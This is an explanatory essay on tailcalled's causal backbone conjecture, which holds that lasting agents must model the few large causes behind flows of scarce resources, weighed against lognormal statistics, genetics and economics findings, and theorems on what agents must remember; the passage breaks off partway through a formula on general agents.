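# Tailcalled's causal backbone conjecture and its bearing on world models

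## What the conjecture claims and what prompted it

The causal backbone conjecture is a hypothesis about what an agent must know about its surroundings to last. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled proposed it on 17 August 2024 in a short, informal post, without proof or data, on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. According to the conjecture, only a small part of everything that happens determines where limited resources such as energy, space and money end up. Tailcalled calls this part the causal backbone. It consists of the flows of limited resources and the entities that can shift those flows. Under the conjecture, anything that lasts must track the parts of the backbone that affect it, and has reason to track the largest of these entities in full.

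Tailcalled's other essays cover quantum mechanics, the statistics of autism questionnaires and how a server engineer decides what to look at. The conjecture relies on seven numbered essays from 7 to 13 August 2024 about measurement and causal inference.

A *world model* is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict and to choose actions. A *selection theorem* is a result that whatever succeeds under some pressure must have a certain internal structure. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* page gives natural selection and the need to turn a profit as examples of such pressure. The theorem itself may prove only that any strategy lacking the structure does worse than some other strategy, which one then expects to win out. Tailcalled frames the conjecture as a "potential selection theorem" in which the structure is a world model that includes the largest causes.

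### The complaint about information

The conjecture continues an argument from tailcalled's preceding post, *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*. The rationalists are the people around LessWrong, and the agent-like structure problem is their question of how agents in the world are built. Tailcalled reconstructs the answer most of them would give. The world evolves by some law, deterministic or random, and contains an agent. A boundary called a Markov blanket separates the agent from everything else, so that inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. Information crosses it as observations coming in and actions going out. From the observations the agent builds something like a Bayesian model, which favours the simplest explanation that predicts what the agent has seen. The agent then takes whichever action is best according to the model. Some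 versions add an internal market in which several interests or world models bargain over the decision.

This picture leaves out energy. Tailcalled suggests two reasons why the omission bothers so few people. First, a general law of evolution can describe a world with or without energy, so the framework looks complete. Second, about 80% of the body's energy goes to muscles and organs outside the brain, so one can treat the brain as a pilot and the body as the machine it steers, and consider energy only as part of how the machine runs. Tailcalled calls this outlook computationalist because it describes an agent as a function from inputs to outputs.

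In the purest version of this picture, Solomonoff induction, the agent considers every computation that could have produced its observations, which no real computer can do. Large neural networks are the practical substitute. According to tailcalled, they work by capturing whatever in one observation helps to predict another, whether or not it is important. Tailcalled calls the resulting problem information overload.

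The damage comes partly from bulk and partly from distortion. Every extra detail makes a model harder to consult, which is why a printed map shows a whole stretch of terrain in one flat colour. Distortion arises because an efficient code tends to store quantities on a logarithmic scale, since uncertainty about a quantity grows in proportion to its size. On that scale the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 10 million to 20 million, and a rare, enormous event gets no special emphasis. Tailcalled grants that people can steer a model with labels but doubts that this scales, and adds that people sometimes struggle with the same problems.

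The worked example is a video of physical cubes. Realistically, one wants to know how the cubes move as rigid bodies, which takes a dozen numbers per cube, three each for position, orientation, velocity and spin. But the video also shows scratches and complicated lighting, which can easily take far more numbers to describe. A model trained to capture predictable information has to learn these too, since a scratch visible in one frame will usually be visible in the next. The standard remedy is to look for a small component of the model that accounts for most of the dynamics. Tailcalled finds this fiddly and close to self-contradictory, because it means maximising information in one part of the model while minimising it in another. They would rather consider how big things are. A scratch displaces orders of magnitude less mass than the cube contains, and odd lighting effects carry less energy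 than the cube. So a representation that correlates with the energy of the system should capture the cubes first, whereas one that maximises information about the observations may mostly capture the scratches.

The comparison with light depends on a condition that tailcalled puts in brackets, which is that mass-energy, the energy equivalent of matter at rest, must be included. Without it, the ranking can reverse. A one-kilogram cube sliding at one metre per second has half a joule of kinetic energy. Direct sunlight, at roughly a thousand watts per square metre, delivers about ten joules every second to one face of that cube if the face is ten centimetres across. Including mass-energy raises the cube's total to some 90 million billion joules, far more than the sunlight delivers, but almost none of that energy has anything to do with how the cube moves. The comparison with scratches is safer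 because it depends only on mass.

Tailcalled has doubts about the proposal and qualifies it with "kinda". A neural network looking at images has no access to the true energies of what they show. The right training objective might solve this, but tailcalled calls that unproven. They also wonder whether the mistake is in an earlier assumption, that only information crosses an agent's boundary. People have a feel for force and energy because their muscles push on things and food keeps their muscles going. One could translate this back into the usual framework by describing an agent that is unsure how large the effects of its actions are and gradually finds out. Tailcalled expects the mathematics to be intricate and does not attempt it.

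A commenter proposed letting the model play, because children learn about blocks by stacking them and knocking them over. Tailcalled answered that knocking cubes over makes new scratches, which will show up in later observations, so a model that predicts the future will still try to predict scratches. Acting on the cubes helps establish their relative sizes but doesn't force the model to concentrate on the larger ones. Tailcalled suspected that this requires an explicit bias toward modelling large things accurately.

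### From limited resources to a backbone

The conjecture gives a reason why such a bias would be useful. It starts from the premise that the universe has limited mass, energy, space and time. Tailcalled also lists money, with a question mark. Everything that happens uses some of these resources, and when causes push in contradictory directions, the one with more resources behind it tends to prevail.

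The interplay of these resources has produced a great deal of complexity. Tailcalled's examples range from the sun and the earth, through life, humanity, society and capitalism, to particular companies and people: the chip designer NVIDIA, the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, Elon Musk, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. The vast majority of this complexity has almost no influence on where resources go or how they develop in the long run. But influence is long-tailed, meaning that its rare largest values are many times the typical one. This statistical picture comes from tailcalled, in *[LDSL#2] Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, where very large causes arise by multiplication and then spread their effects by addition. A few entities therefore have exceptional influence,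 and tailcalled thinks one can observe which ones are likely to have it.

The conjecture is a candidate selection theorem because it describes a selection pressure. What tailcalled calls "heterogenous fluctuations" sometimes shift the distribution of resources massively, and whoever relied on the old distribution and is not ready for the new one goes extinct, or at least becomes less prominent. A town that lives off a single mine is in this position when the price of the ore collapses. Tailcalled concludes from this that there is a "universal backbone" of causes that really matter, made up of the pathways of the resources and the entities able to shift them, and that one needs to model the parts directly relevant to oneself. This argument moves quickly from being ready to having a model, since a town with large savings might also survive the collapse without ever having followed the ore market.

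In the last step of the argument, if all the surviving agents model the backbone, they all respond to it, so everything becomes tightly connected to it. The parts of the backbone also become connected to one another. For example, if a small manufacturer depends on a bank that adjusts its lending according to what it expects from the oil market, a change at Saudi Aramco can affect the manufacturer through the bank's expectations, even if the manufacturer buys no oil. Tailcalled therefore argues that agents will tend to have an incentive to model the top of the backbone in full, including branches far from their own.

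It helps to pull apart three claims here, because they need different support:

- Influence over resources is concentrated in a few entities. This is a claim about the world, and it could be true even if no agent ever modelled anything.
- An agent that is to last must model the parts of the backbone that bear on it. This requires the concentration, and also an argument that agents without such a model fail.
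- An agent gains from modelling the whole top of the backbone. This requires, in addition, that the parts are so tightly connected that distant ones repay the effort of following them.

Each claim requires more to be true of the world than the one before, and tailcalled states it more cautiously. One "needs" to model what is directly relevant, while there "will tend to be an incentive" to model the whole top. The time and attention it takes to follow a dozen giant companies can outweigh that incentive, since these are limited resources too, and tailcalled doesn't estimate when the benefit is worth the effort. Someone could accept that influence is concentrated and that agents need a local model, and still think that most agents do well to ignore the top.

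Tailcalled thinks most of the complexity in the world lies off the backbone and hardly affects it, and does not claim that the backbone explains most of what happens. The scratches on a cube, for example, have causes, and a person who wants to understand the scratches should study those causes. The conjecture is about which causes an agent most needs to know about. In this it differs from the result tailcalled considers closest, John Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem, which derives a model of a system from the demands of a sufficiently rich set of tasks. Scarcity is meant to pick out something worth modelling without requiring the agent to model everything.

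### What counts as large

All of this assumes some way to tell which causes are large. Tailcalled writes that the cause with more resources wins "almost by definition". But if a cause counts as having more resources *because* it won, then the claim that larger causes win can never be false, and it can't help an agent decide what to watch. The claim is useful only if an agent can measure the causes' sizes before one of them wins.

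Physical energy would meet that demand, since instruments can measure it in advance. But a commenter on the energy post objected that people do not care about most energy. More than 99% of the enormous amount of heat in the oceans is unavailable because it is in a high-entropy state, too evenly spread out to drive anything. People exploit free energy, the portion that can do work, and the commenter thought that agents learn to spot it quickly because doing so reduces their uncertainty with so little effort. On this view, the information-based picture already explains how agents find the energy that matters. Tailcalled conceded that free energy is especially important but was unconvinced that rationalists give it as much attention as the commenter supposed. They added that free energy is cheap, so that anyone with a power outlet and a snack cabinet is "pretty unconstrained" by it.

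The objection seriously weakens the idea of ranking causes by total energy. It also applies to the cubes, because their extra energy over the light was mass-energy that nobody in the example could use. Tailcalled's reply raises another problem. If free energy hardly constrains people in rich countries, it cannot be the scarce resource that decides contests among them. Some other resource must decide them, perhaps money or attention, and physics has no unit for those. In the same exchange, tailcalled acknowledged that they know of nothing like the equations of mechanics for politics, nutrition or programming, although they believe the point about energy and agency applies there too. Later, in a reply to Stephen Fowler's *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, they suggested entropy production as a possible measure.

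In the numbered essay of 12 August, five days before the conjecture, tailcalled had already worked on how to compare sizes. Things of the same kind are easy to compare. One can set them against each other, as a balance scale does with two weights, or let each act on the same instrument, as when a person lifts two objects in turn and feels which takes more effort. A balance is a contest, so "the heavier side sinks" looks as circular as "the larger cause wins". Weight avoids the circularity because its ranking carries over to other comparisons, so the object that sinks on the scale is also harder to lift. A measure of resources would have to do the same, ranking causes on one occasion in a way that predicts which prevails on another.

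Things of different kinds are harder to compare. Finding the main reasons for an election result, for example, requires comparing scandals, policy positions and the candidates' personal traits, and vote counts from each district do not show how to compare them. Tailcalled accepts that some subjectivity is unavoidable, since there is no correct answer to whether an apple is more than an orange. But a tank is obviously more than a piece of dust, and tailcalled takes this as a sign that a sensible ordering exists once things differ by orders of magnitude. Tailcalled finds it unsatisfying to derive this ordering by extracting the common factor from many different ways of ranking things, because the result depends on which rankings are included and it is unclear what the factor would mean causally.

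Their own proposal is to ask which things can produce which. A blanket sheds dust as a side effect, whereas producing a tank takes a factory and an industrial state preparing for war. Larger things generally produce smaller ones, and conservation of mass and energy prevents smaller things from producing larger ones without external support. This test avoids the circularity, since one can find out that factories make tanks without waiting to see who wins the war. But it leaves most pairs of things unranked because, as with the apple and the orange, neither produces the other. The exception for external support is also wide. An acorn becomes an oak by drawing on soil and sunlight, and a founder with a good pitch can build a large company with other people's money.

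That exception matters a lot here because the backbone includes entities that can *shift* the flow of resources as well as the flow itself. Yudkowsky commands a tiny fraction of the resources Saudi Aramco does, so if he belongs on the same list, it must be for his effect on what other people do with theirs. Asking what produces what might rank the oil company above the tanks that run on its fuel, but it's not obvious where it would rank a writer. Ranking people like him would require a measure of leverage, meaning how much of the flow changes when one person acts differently, and tailcalled doesn't offer one.

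## Why a few large causes might dominate

Tailcalled expects influence to be concentrated because of a multiply-then-add picture they call linear diffusion of sparse lognormals (LDSL), which underlies the conjecture. On the contents page of the essays, *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals*, tailcalled blames the neglect of this pattern for what is wrong with "scientism, reductionism, academia, and much of society".

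Causes that contribute separately are added, written X := Y + Z. A cup of tea and a fireplace both warm a cold person, and each works without the other. Tailcalled calls this diffusion. Causes that depend on each other are multiplied, written X := Y * Z. A business needs both a skilled entrepreneur and a market opportunity, and if either is zero there is no business. Multiplying many factors can produce outcomes of very different sizes even when every factor is ordinary. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou explain in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* that this sum tends towards a bell curve when there are many independent factors. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve is lognormal.

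Tailcalled illustrates the model with an epidemic. Most of the countless germs going around make little difference, but occasionally one becomes better at passing from person to person. New infections come from infected people meeting uninfected ones, so the two numbers multiply, and a small change in the germ can have a huge effect. Suppose each case of one germ infects 0.9 other people on average and each case of another infects 1.5. Starting from one case each, the twentieth round of infection brings about 0.1 new cases of the first germ and 3,300 of the second. Consequences such as missed work grow with the number of sick people but don't multiply on their own, so they add to whatever else is going on. Sometimes such an effect sets off another multiplication, and then it may die out or explode. Tailcalled compares extreme outcomes to concentrated stores of free energy, which must mostly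 disperse and can only come from earlier stores. The comparison links LDSL to the conjecture's limited resources, but it is only an analogy.

A single inefficient operation can account for almost all of a program's running time. Suppose an inefficiently written operation takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond. If the program runs it once, nobody will notice. If it runs once for each of 10,000 data points, the user waits 10 seconds. If it runs for every pair of those points, it runs 100 million times and takes about 28 hours. In a program containing all three, the last accounts for 99.99% of the running time, and fixing the other two would save 10 seconds. Programmers therefore measure where a program spends its time before they optimise it.

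### Looking for "the" cause

Tailcalled (2024), in *[LDSL#0] Some epistemological conundrums*, asked why people so often want "the" cause of something. Standard statistical frameworks treat causation as a function from inputs to outputs, and they describe many effects without singling out one input as the cause. LDSL suggests an answer. If an outcome is a sum of contributions and most of them are negligible, listing the one or two largest explains it almost completely. Tailcalled calls the search for these largest contributions root cause analysis and contrasts it with effect size estimation, which asks how much an outcome changes when a given input does.

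Tailcalled has two objections to treating the first method as a case of the second, in which one sets each input to zero in turn and sees which makes the most difference. The root cause may not be among the inputs, since it may be a combination of several or come from outside the system. The calculation also requires a detailed model of nearly everything. Tailcalled would instead look for the most extreme things happening in the system, or work backwards from the outcome and examine only the parts that matter to it. Both of these approaches need a record like a company's accounts, with every large item entered, because a small random sample would probably miss the item that matters.

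This explains what "the" cause means when effects add, but not when they multiply. Without either the entrepreneur or the opportunity, there would be no business, so each could be given all the credit. Tailcalled also treats a long list of causes as evidence of a badly framed analysis. That may be sensible advice for an engineer, but it makes the theory hard to test because it dismisses in advance the cases where many small causes are responsible.

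### Why statistics might miss the large causes

Tailcalled argues that ordinary statistics tends to find common things rather than large causes, however much those causes matter. For example, an engineer monitoring servers may see readings that fluctuate roughly in proportion to the load. The engineer would naturally take logarithms, which makes the noise roughly constant in size and keeps a few outliers from dominating the averages. But this also shrinks the outliers that the engineer may most need to know about.

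Let X be the ordinary level of the quantity, and suppose that N cases form a subgroup in which it is higher by β. Let E be the random factor that multiplies each reading, and sd(log E) the standard deviation of its logarithm. The subgroup's statistical signal, roughly the number of standard errors by which it stands out, is then

log(1 + β/X) · √N / sd(log E).

According to tailcalled, a cause's importance is more like βN, the total extra amount. If X and sd(log E) are both 1, ten thousand cases raised by 0.1 have a signal of 9.5 and an importance of 1,000. One case raised by 10,000 has an importance of 10,000, ten times as much, but a slightly weaker signal of 9.2. Doubling that signal would take either three more such cases or a rise of 100 million instead of 10,000.

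That bias depends on β being large compared with X. When β is small, log(1 + β/X) is close to β/X, so the signal grows in proportion to β but only with the square root of N. Of two equally important subgroups, the rarer one, which has the larger effect, therefore stands out more. In the table, importance is 1,000 throughout, and X and sd(log E) are again 1.

| Rise per case (β) | Cases (N) | Signal |
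|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 |

The signal peaks when the rise is about four times the ordinary level. The formula favours common things when the rise is larger than this, as tailcalled says, and rare things when it is smaller. So the argument works for the extreme outliers that interest tailcalled but fails for the modest effects in many statistical studies.

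An outlier with a signal of 9.2 would pass any usual test, but Tailcalled worries that with hundreds of thousands of subgroups, an analyst will find many trivial ones before reaching those that matter. This is the information overload that the conjecture describes. A fairly simple partial remedy is to sort the detected subgroups by estimated βN, which puts the single enormous case above the 10,000 slightly raised ones. Sorting doesn't help with large causes that are too rare or too noisy to detect. Tailcalled thinks Bayesian methods have much the same problem, unless their users are willing to act on small probabilities of something very large, at the risk of believing anyone who promises them a vast enough payoff.

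A reader found the essays intriguing but hard to grasp and asked for a toy model with every assumption stated and the numbers worked out. Tailcalled had considered this and saw three options. A complete simulation would need very long code and ideas from essays not yet written. One that started from ready-made distributions would look arbitrary, since different distributions give different results. One that showed a single aspect of LDSL would be fairly robust on that aspect but wrong about the others. Tailcalled asked which the reader would prefer. The sequence later stopped, with a note that the backlog of essays had run out and more would follow. Another reader commented on the opening essay that it had mostly taught them which tools to avoid, and that they couldn't think of a case where it had helped them pick a better one.

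### How wide the spread must be

A simulation would have needed to show how much causes must differ in size before a few dominate. Multiplication alone doesn't guarantee differences that large. If each of a thousand causes is a product of factors close to 1, the causes will all be about the same size and none will matter much.

Physicists and mathematicians have worked out the condition while studying the random energy model, a simple model of a kind of disordered magnet called a spin glass. The model's central quantity is a sum of independent lognormal terms, and *Complex Random Energy Model* (Kabluchko and Klimovsky, 2012) describes how the sum's behavior changes as the terms become more unequal. If the terms are n causes whose logarithms have standard deviation s, the change comes at s = √(2 ln n). Above this value the few largest causes dominate the total, and below it the total is close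 to its average.

A rough calculation shows when the largest causes dominate. If the logarithms of n causes follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the median cause is 1, the largest logarithm is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the middle. The largest cause is therefore about exp(s√(2 ln n)), while the expected total is n · exp(s²/2). Dividing the largest cause by this total gives a ratio whose logarithm is about −(s − √(2 ln n))²/2. When s is well below the threshold √(2 ln n), the largest cause is a tiny fraction of the total. When s is above it, the expected total depends on causes so extreme that a set of n will hardly ever contain one. The actual total then usually falls far short of the expected total and consists mainly of the largest few causes.

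For a thousand causes the threshold is 3.7, so a cause one standard deviation above the median must be about 41 times as large as the median. For a million causes the threshold is 5.3, or a factor of about 190. Adding more small causes therefore makes it harder for a few to dominate. These results are for very large n, so with a thousand causes the change around the threshold should be gradual.

How soon the largest products dominate a sum also depends on the distribution of their factors. Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, studied sums of products whose factors can follow many different distributions. In one example, someone breaks each stick in a large collection at a random point, keeps the left piece, breaks that again, and so on. With a thousand sticks, his formula implies that it takes about 36 rounds for the largest remaining pieces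 to dominate the total mass. Treating the pieces as lognormal would give 14, because a lognormal distribution overestimates the size of the largest pieces, which can't be longer than the original stick.

The conjecture might not require a single dominant cause. Tailcalled's list of influential entities has about a dozen entries, and a dozen causes could matter a great deal without any one being much larger than the rest. Formulas from Romeo and colleagues imply that the top 1% of lognormal causes supply half the expected total when s is about 2.3 (each standard deviation multiplies a cause's size by ten), but only 9% when s is 1.

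A few causes can also dominate the changes in a total with less inequality than they need to dominate the total itself. If each cause fluctuates independently and in proportion to its size, the variance of the total is proportional to the sum of the squared sizes. Squaring a lognormal quantity doubles s, so a few causes dominate the fluctuations once s passes half the threshold for the total. For a thousand causes, that half is about 1.9. This helps tailcalled's case because the conjecture is about shifts in resources, and an engineer usually wants to know why the load has jumped today. But LDSL assumes a large spread, and tailcalled doesn't estimate the spread for any real system.

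### Genes as a test case

Tailcalled made the software comparison in reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had proposed genetics as a model for the rest of life. In that model, a trait such as height results from a great many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Tailcalled thought life usually looks more like the slow program. For example, multiple sclerosis explains little of the variation in depression across a population, but it has a huge effect on the people whose depression it causes.

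A commenter replied that many small effects add up to a bell curve, and that this probably happens in genetics. Tailcalled doubted that it happens even there, citing "missing heritability". Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for, and family studies had found more of it than geneticists could trace to common variants. Tailcalled suggested that rare variants with large effects might explain the difference. If those turned out to be negligible, the genes might combine multiplicatively, or they might set off a few large processes in the body that dominate the trait.

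Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues have since tested the first suggestion directly in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Nature, 2026; online November 2025). They analysed 34 traits and the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry. On average, the variants they measured captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants (frequency of at least 1%) accounted for 68 percentage points and rarer ones for 20. The rare share may be an overestimate, because the team selected traits for which they could detect a rare-variant contribution. The strongest single association was with a small deletion that raises the level of a blood enzyme, and it explained about 3% of the variation in that enzyme.

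Height fits Alexander's picture especially well. According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, an earlier study found 12,111 common-variant associations that together accounted for about 40% of the variance in height, or about 0.003% each on average.

Wainschtein and colleagues left variants with a frequency below 0.01% out of their main analysis and warned that estimates for them are unreliable. Including them changed most results little, so they offer the idea little support. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a geneticist's commentary, puts their average addition at about 0.12%. It also argues that twin studies had exaggerated the gap and that interactions between genes play a limited role on average, though body mass index may be an exception. This limited role counts against tailcalled's second suggestion for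 traits on the scales researchers normally use. However, tailcalled had already proposed that those scales are often logarithmic, which would make multiplied effects look like added ones. These studies don't address the third suggestion, which concerns what happens in the body after the genes have acted.

However, a share of variance is a poor measure of what matters to a particular patient. A variant that few people carry contributes little to a population's variance even if it transforms its carriers' lives, which was tailcalled's point about multiple sclerosis. *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes* reports 1,703 links between genes and diseases or other yes-or-no traits. The median odds ratio was 12.4, meaning that carriers typically had about twelve times the odds of the condition. The researchers found these links by pooling rare variants within each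 gene, and testing one variant at a time would have missed 83% of them. Rare variants are hard to detect unless their effects are large, so the median exaggerates the typical effect. Still, large rare causes exist in genetics and standard searches overlook many of them, though they don't account for most of the differences between people.

In the same exchange, the commenter offered the speeds of atoms in a gas as a clearer case of many small effects. Tailcalled replied that someone has to fill the gas canister, by compressing air for example, and that this is the large cause behind the small movements. This is a fair explanation of why the gas is there, but almost any collection of small things has some larger process behind it. If finding one always counts in favour of LDSL, no collection of small causes can count against it.

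### Large firms and the economy

Economics offers better support and is closer to the resource flows the conjecture describes, though Tailcalled does not cite this work in the conjecture or the essays behind it. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) asked whether the independent ups and downs of individual firms can move a whole economy. Economists traditionally thought not, because these changes should cancel out. If a million firms of equal size each fluctuate independently by 12% a year, their total fluctuates by only 0.012%, whereas actual output varies by around 1%.

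But firms differ greatly in size. In the United States their sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. Under this law the fluctuations shrink with the logarithm of the number of firms instead of its square root. For a million firms, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Gabaix calculated that independent shocks to firms could make US output vary by about 1.7% a year, which is large enough to explain ordinary business cycles. The calculation used the concentration of sales in 2008 and allowed for firms hiring more labour and using more capital when productivity rises.

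He then checked how closely the economy followed its largest firms from 1952 to 2008. For each of the 100 largest, he took the growth in sales per worker, subtracted the average across large firms, and weighted the difference by the firm's sales relative to the whole economy. The sum of these figures explained about a third of the variation in output growth, though estimates ranged from roughly a quarter to a half depending on the version of the calculation. This is strong evidence of concentration, since there were more than five million firms, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variation to other causes.

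The direction of causation is harder to establish, because a boom also makes large firms grow. Subtracting the average growth of the other large firms, or of those in the same industry, removes shocks that affect them all equally. It doesn't remove a shared shock to which the biggest firm is unusually sensitive, and Gabaix acknowledges that this problem has no general solution. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) extended the idea across countries and found that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller economies, and those more open to trade, are more volatile.

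Gabaix excluded oil and energy firms from the test because energy prices distort their sales, and financial firms because their sales don't measure output the way other firms' sales do. His result therefore provides no direct evidence about oil producers such as Saudi Aramco, one of the companies tailcalled put at the top of the backbone.

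## Whether a successful agent must model the largest causes

Gabaix's result is about the economy, not what people in it know. A baker can stay in business for forty years without following any of the 100 largest firms. To argue from concentrated influence that agents need to know about the largest causes, tailcalled needs a selection theorem showing that success depends on having a model. Tailcalled proposed the conjecture in response to the best-known attempt at such a theorem.

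### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that acts on a system to control an outcome, as a control tower does with aircraft. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible. Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator's actions sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded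 that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

This is a very weak sense of "model", since a regulator that does the same thing in every state would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which removes much of the reason for having a model. Low entropy only means that outcomes are predictable, so an airport where every landing went wrong in the same way would count as perfectly regulated. Conant and Ashby allowed that other regulators might do just as well, but called them "unnecessarily complex". The paper has over 1,700 citations according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

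*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) replaced entropy with expected utility, the average payoff, and gave the regulator a memory. The regulator first sees some data X about the system S and stores a summary M. Later it receives more data Y, which determines the decision problem, or "game", it faces, and it must act on M and Y alone. M should contain as little information as possible while still allowing optimal play. Wentworth proved that if the set of games is rich enough, M must be equivalent to P(S|X), the full probability distribution over the system's states given the data X.

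If two values of X give the same distribution, they call for the same strategy, so remembering which one occurred would waste memory. If they give different distributions, the regulator must remember the difference, provided the set of games is rich enough. This means that for every pair of different distributions the data could produce, the best strategy differs in at least one game. For example, an agent that only decides whether to carry an umbrella can probably treat a 60% and a 61% chance of rain alike, but it must distinguish them if it might also face a bet worth taking only above 60.5%.

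### Why tailcalled rejects the rich set of tasks

Wentworth's condition depends on whether the best strategy differs, not on how much the difference is worth, so that bet could be for a penny. If the best strategy in even one possible game depends on the scratches on a cube, an optimal regulator must remember them as faithfully as the cube's position.

Tailcalled had found the assumption "a bit fishy" but accepted it because uncertainty about future tasks might justify it. The work on LDSL changed their mind. They now call it "extremely disastrously wrong", since an agent that prepares for every game will run into information overload. Wentworth's proof states the condition openly, so the disagreement is about whether real agents ever meet it, not whether the proof is valid. Tailcalled would derive what an agent must model from its limited resources instead of from a rich set of tasks.

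This example of that replacement is not tailcalled's. An agent learns the results of 1,000 fair coin flips but can remember only one. It must later state every result, and it loses a stake for each one it gets wrong. The stake is 1,000 for one flip and 1 for each of the others. The agent guesses the results it has forgotten, so on average it loses half the stake on each of those flips.

| What the agent remembers | Expected loss on the large flip | Expected loss on the small flips | Total |
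|---|---|---|---|
| The large flip | 0 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| One small flip | 500 | 499 | 999 |

Every flip carries exactly one bit of information, so an agent that only maximised information would have no reason to prefer the large one. The stakes provide that reason and also determine how much memory is worth having. Remembering the large flip reduces the agent's loss by 500, and remembering any other reduces it by 0.5. If storing a bit adds 1 to the loss, the agent should store only the large flip's bit. Wentworth's regulator has to play optimally, so it would store all 1,000 bits.

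But the flip is large only for this agent. An exporter may have most at stake on an exchange rate, and a fisherman on the cod stock in one bay. If a thousand agents each needed to remember a different fact, there would be no universal backbone. Tailcalled argues that agents with different stakes still share a backbone because everything is connected to the same few entities at the top.

### When nearby signals are enough

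Something can be connected to what an agent needs to predict and still not be worth modeling. Suppose the agent could instead remember whether a distant company had a good year, which matches the large flip 90% of the time. Remembering this would cut the expected loss on the large flip from 500 to 100, which is far better than remembering a small flip. But remembering the large flip itself would cut that loss to zero, and also remembering the company's year would then add nothing.

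In an economy, prices can play the part of the large flip. A drought abroad may matter to a baker only through the price of flour. If so, once the baker knows what flour costs and will cost, news of the drought can't change the best decision, because it doesn't change the odds of anything the baker cares about. Similarly, a small manufacturer whose bank watches the oil market mainly needs to know the terms of its loan. If nearby signals were always this good, modelling the top of the backbone would be wasted effort, however tightly connected everything was. In practice, signals often come late. Today's flour price is little help in deciding whether to buy a second oven, and knowing about a distant cause may help the baker forecast next year's price.

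The bigger problem is a shift that changes how the signals behave. Suppose the government caps the price of flour. The price now stays low during a shortage, and a baker who has only learned that low prices go with plentiful flour will fail to stock up. Tailcalled expects this kind of shift to ruin the unprepared. Even so, the baker mostly needs to know that there is a cap and to find another sign of shortages, which requires much less than a model of the government.

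*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that fits this case. An agent is placed in one of several domains, which are versions of the environment that respond differently to its actions, without being told which. Suppose that two domains require different actions in the same visible state, that every near-optimal policy reaches that state with probability at least ρ, and that a wrong action there reduces the agent's return by at least g. If the agent's memory is the same in both domains, it must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, and so it loses at least ρg/2 in that domain (the bound is smaller if the agent discounts the future). Any agent that does better than this in both domains must therefore remember something that distinguishes them. An agent can treat the two domains as one if the same actions work well in both.

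Unlike Wentworth's condition, this one depends on the size of the stakes. If the agent reaches the state half the time and a wrong action loses 10, the theorem applies only to agents that lose less than 2.5. If a wrong action loses 10,000, the theorem applies to any agent that loses less than 2,500. So even a mediocre agent must remember distinctions when the stakes are high enough, much as tailcalled suggests, though the stakes are still measured by the agent's own losses.

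### What it takes to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, derived a need to know distant causes as well. Their main theorem has the following assumptions:

- The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, each with finitely many values, and the set includes all common causes.
- The agent makes one decision, which affects its payoff directly but doesn't change the environment.
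- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and responds optimally to every local shift and every random mixture of local shifts. A local shift changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.

For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and joint probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly influence its payoff. The proof varies the mixture of shifts until the best decision changes. At that point two decisions have the same expected payoff, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine them all. If the agent's expected payoff is up to δ below the best possible, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small,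 and it may leave out weak causal links.

Under these assumptions, a baker who could cope with every shift would have to know how droughts affect flour prices. This partly fills the gap in tailcalled's argument by giving a reason to model causes far upstream, even if the baker needs only the price in normal times. But that reason applies to minor upstream causes as well as major ones. It also depends on a rich set of shifts instead of a rich set of tasks, and an agent ready for every possible shift is about as idealised as one ready for every game. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would need less complete causal knowledge. Tailcalled's extinction argument concerns only shifts that actually happen and do serious damage.

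The assumption that decisions don't change the environment excludes the entities at the top of the backbone, which are there because they can redirect resources. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops this assumption.

### What it takes to pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current one in full, and it can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions and doesn't randomise. People can give it any goal that consists of up to n steps in order, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of every transition, meaning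 a move from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

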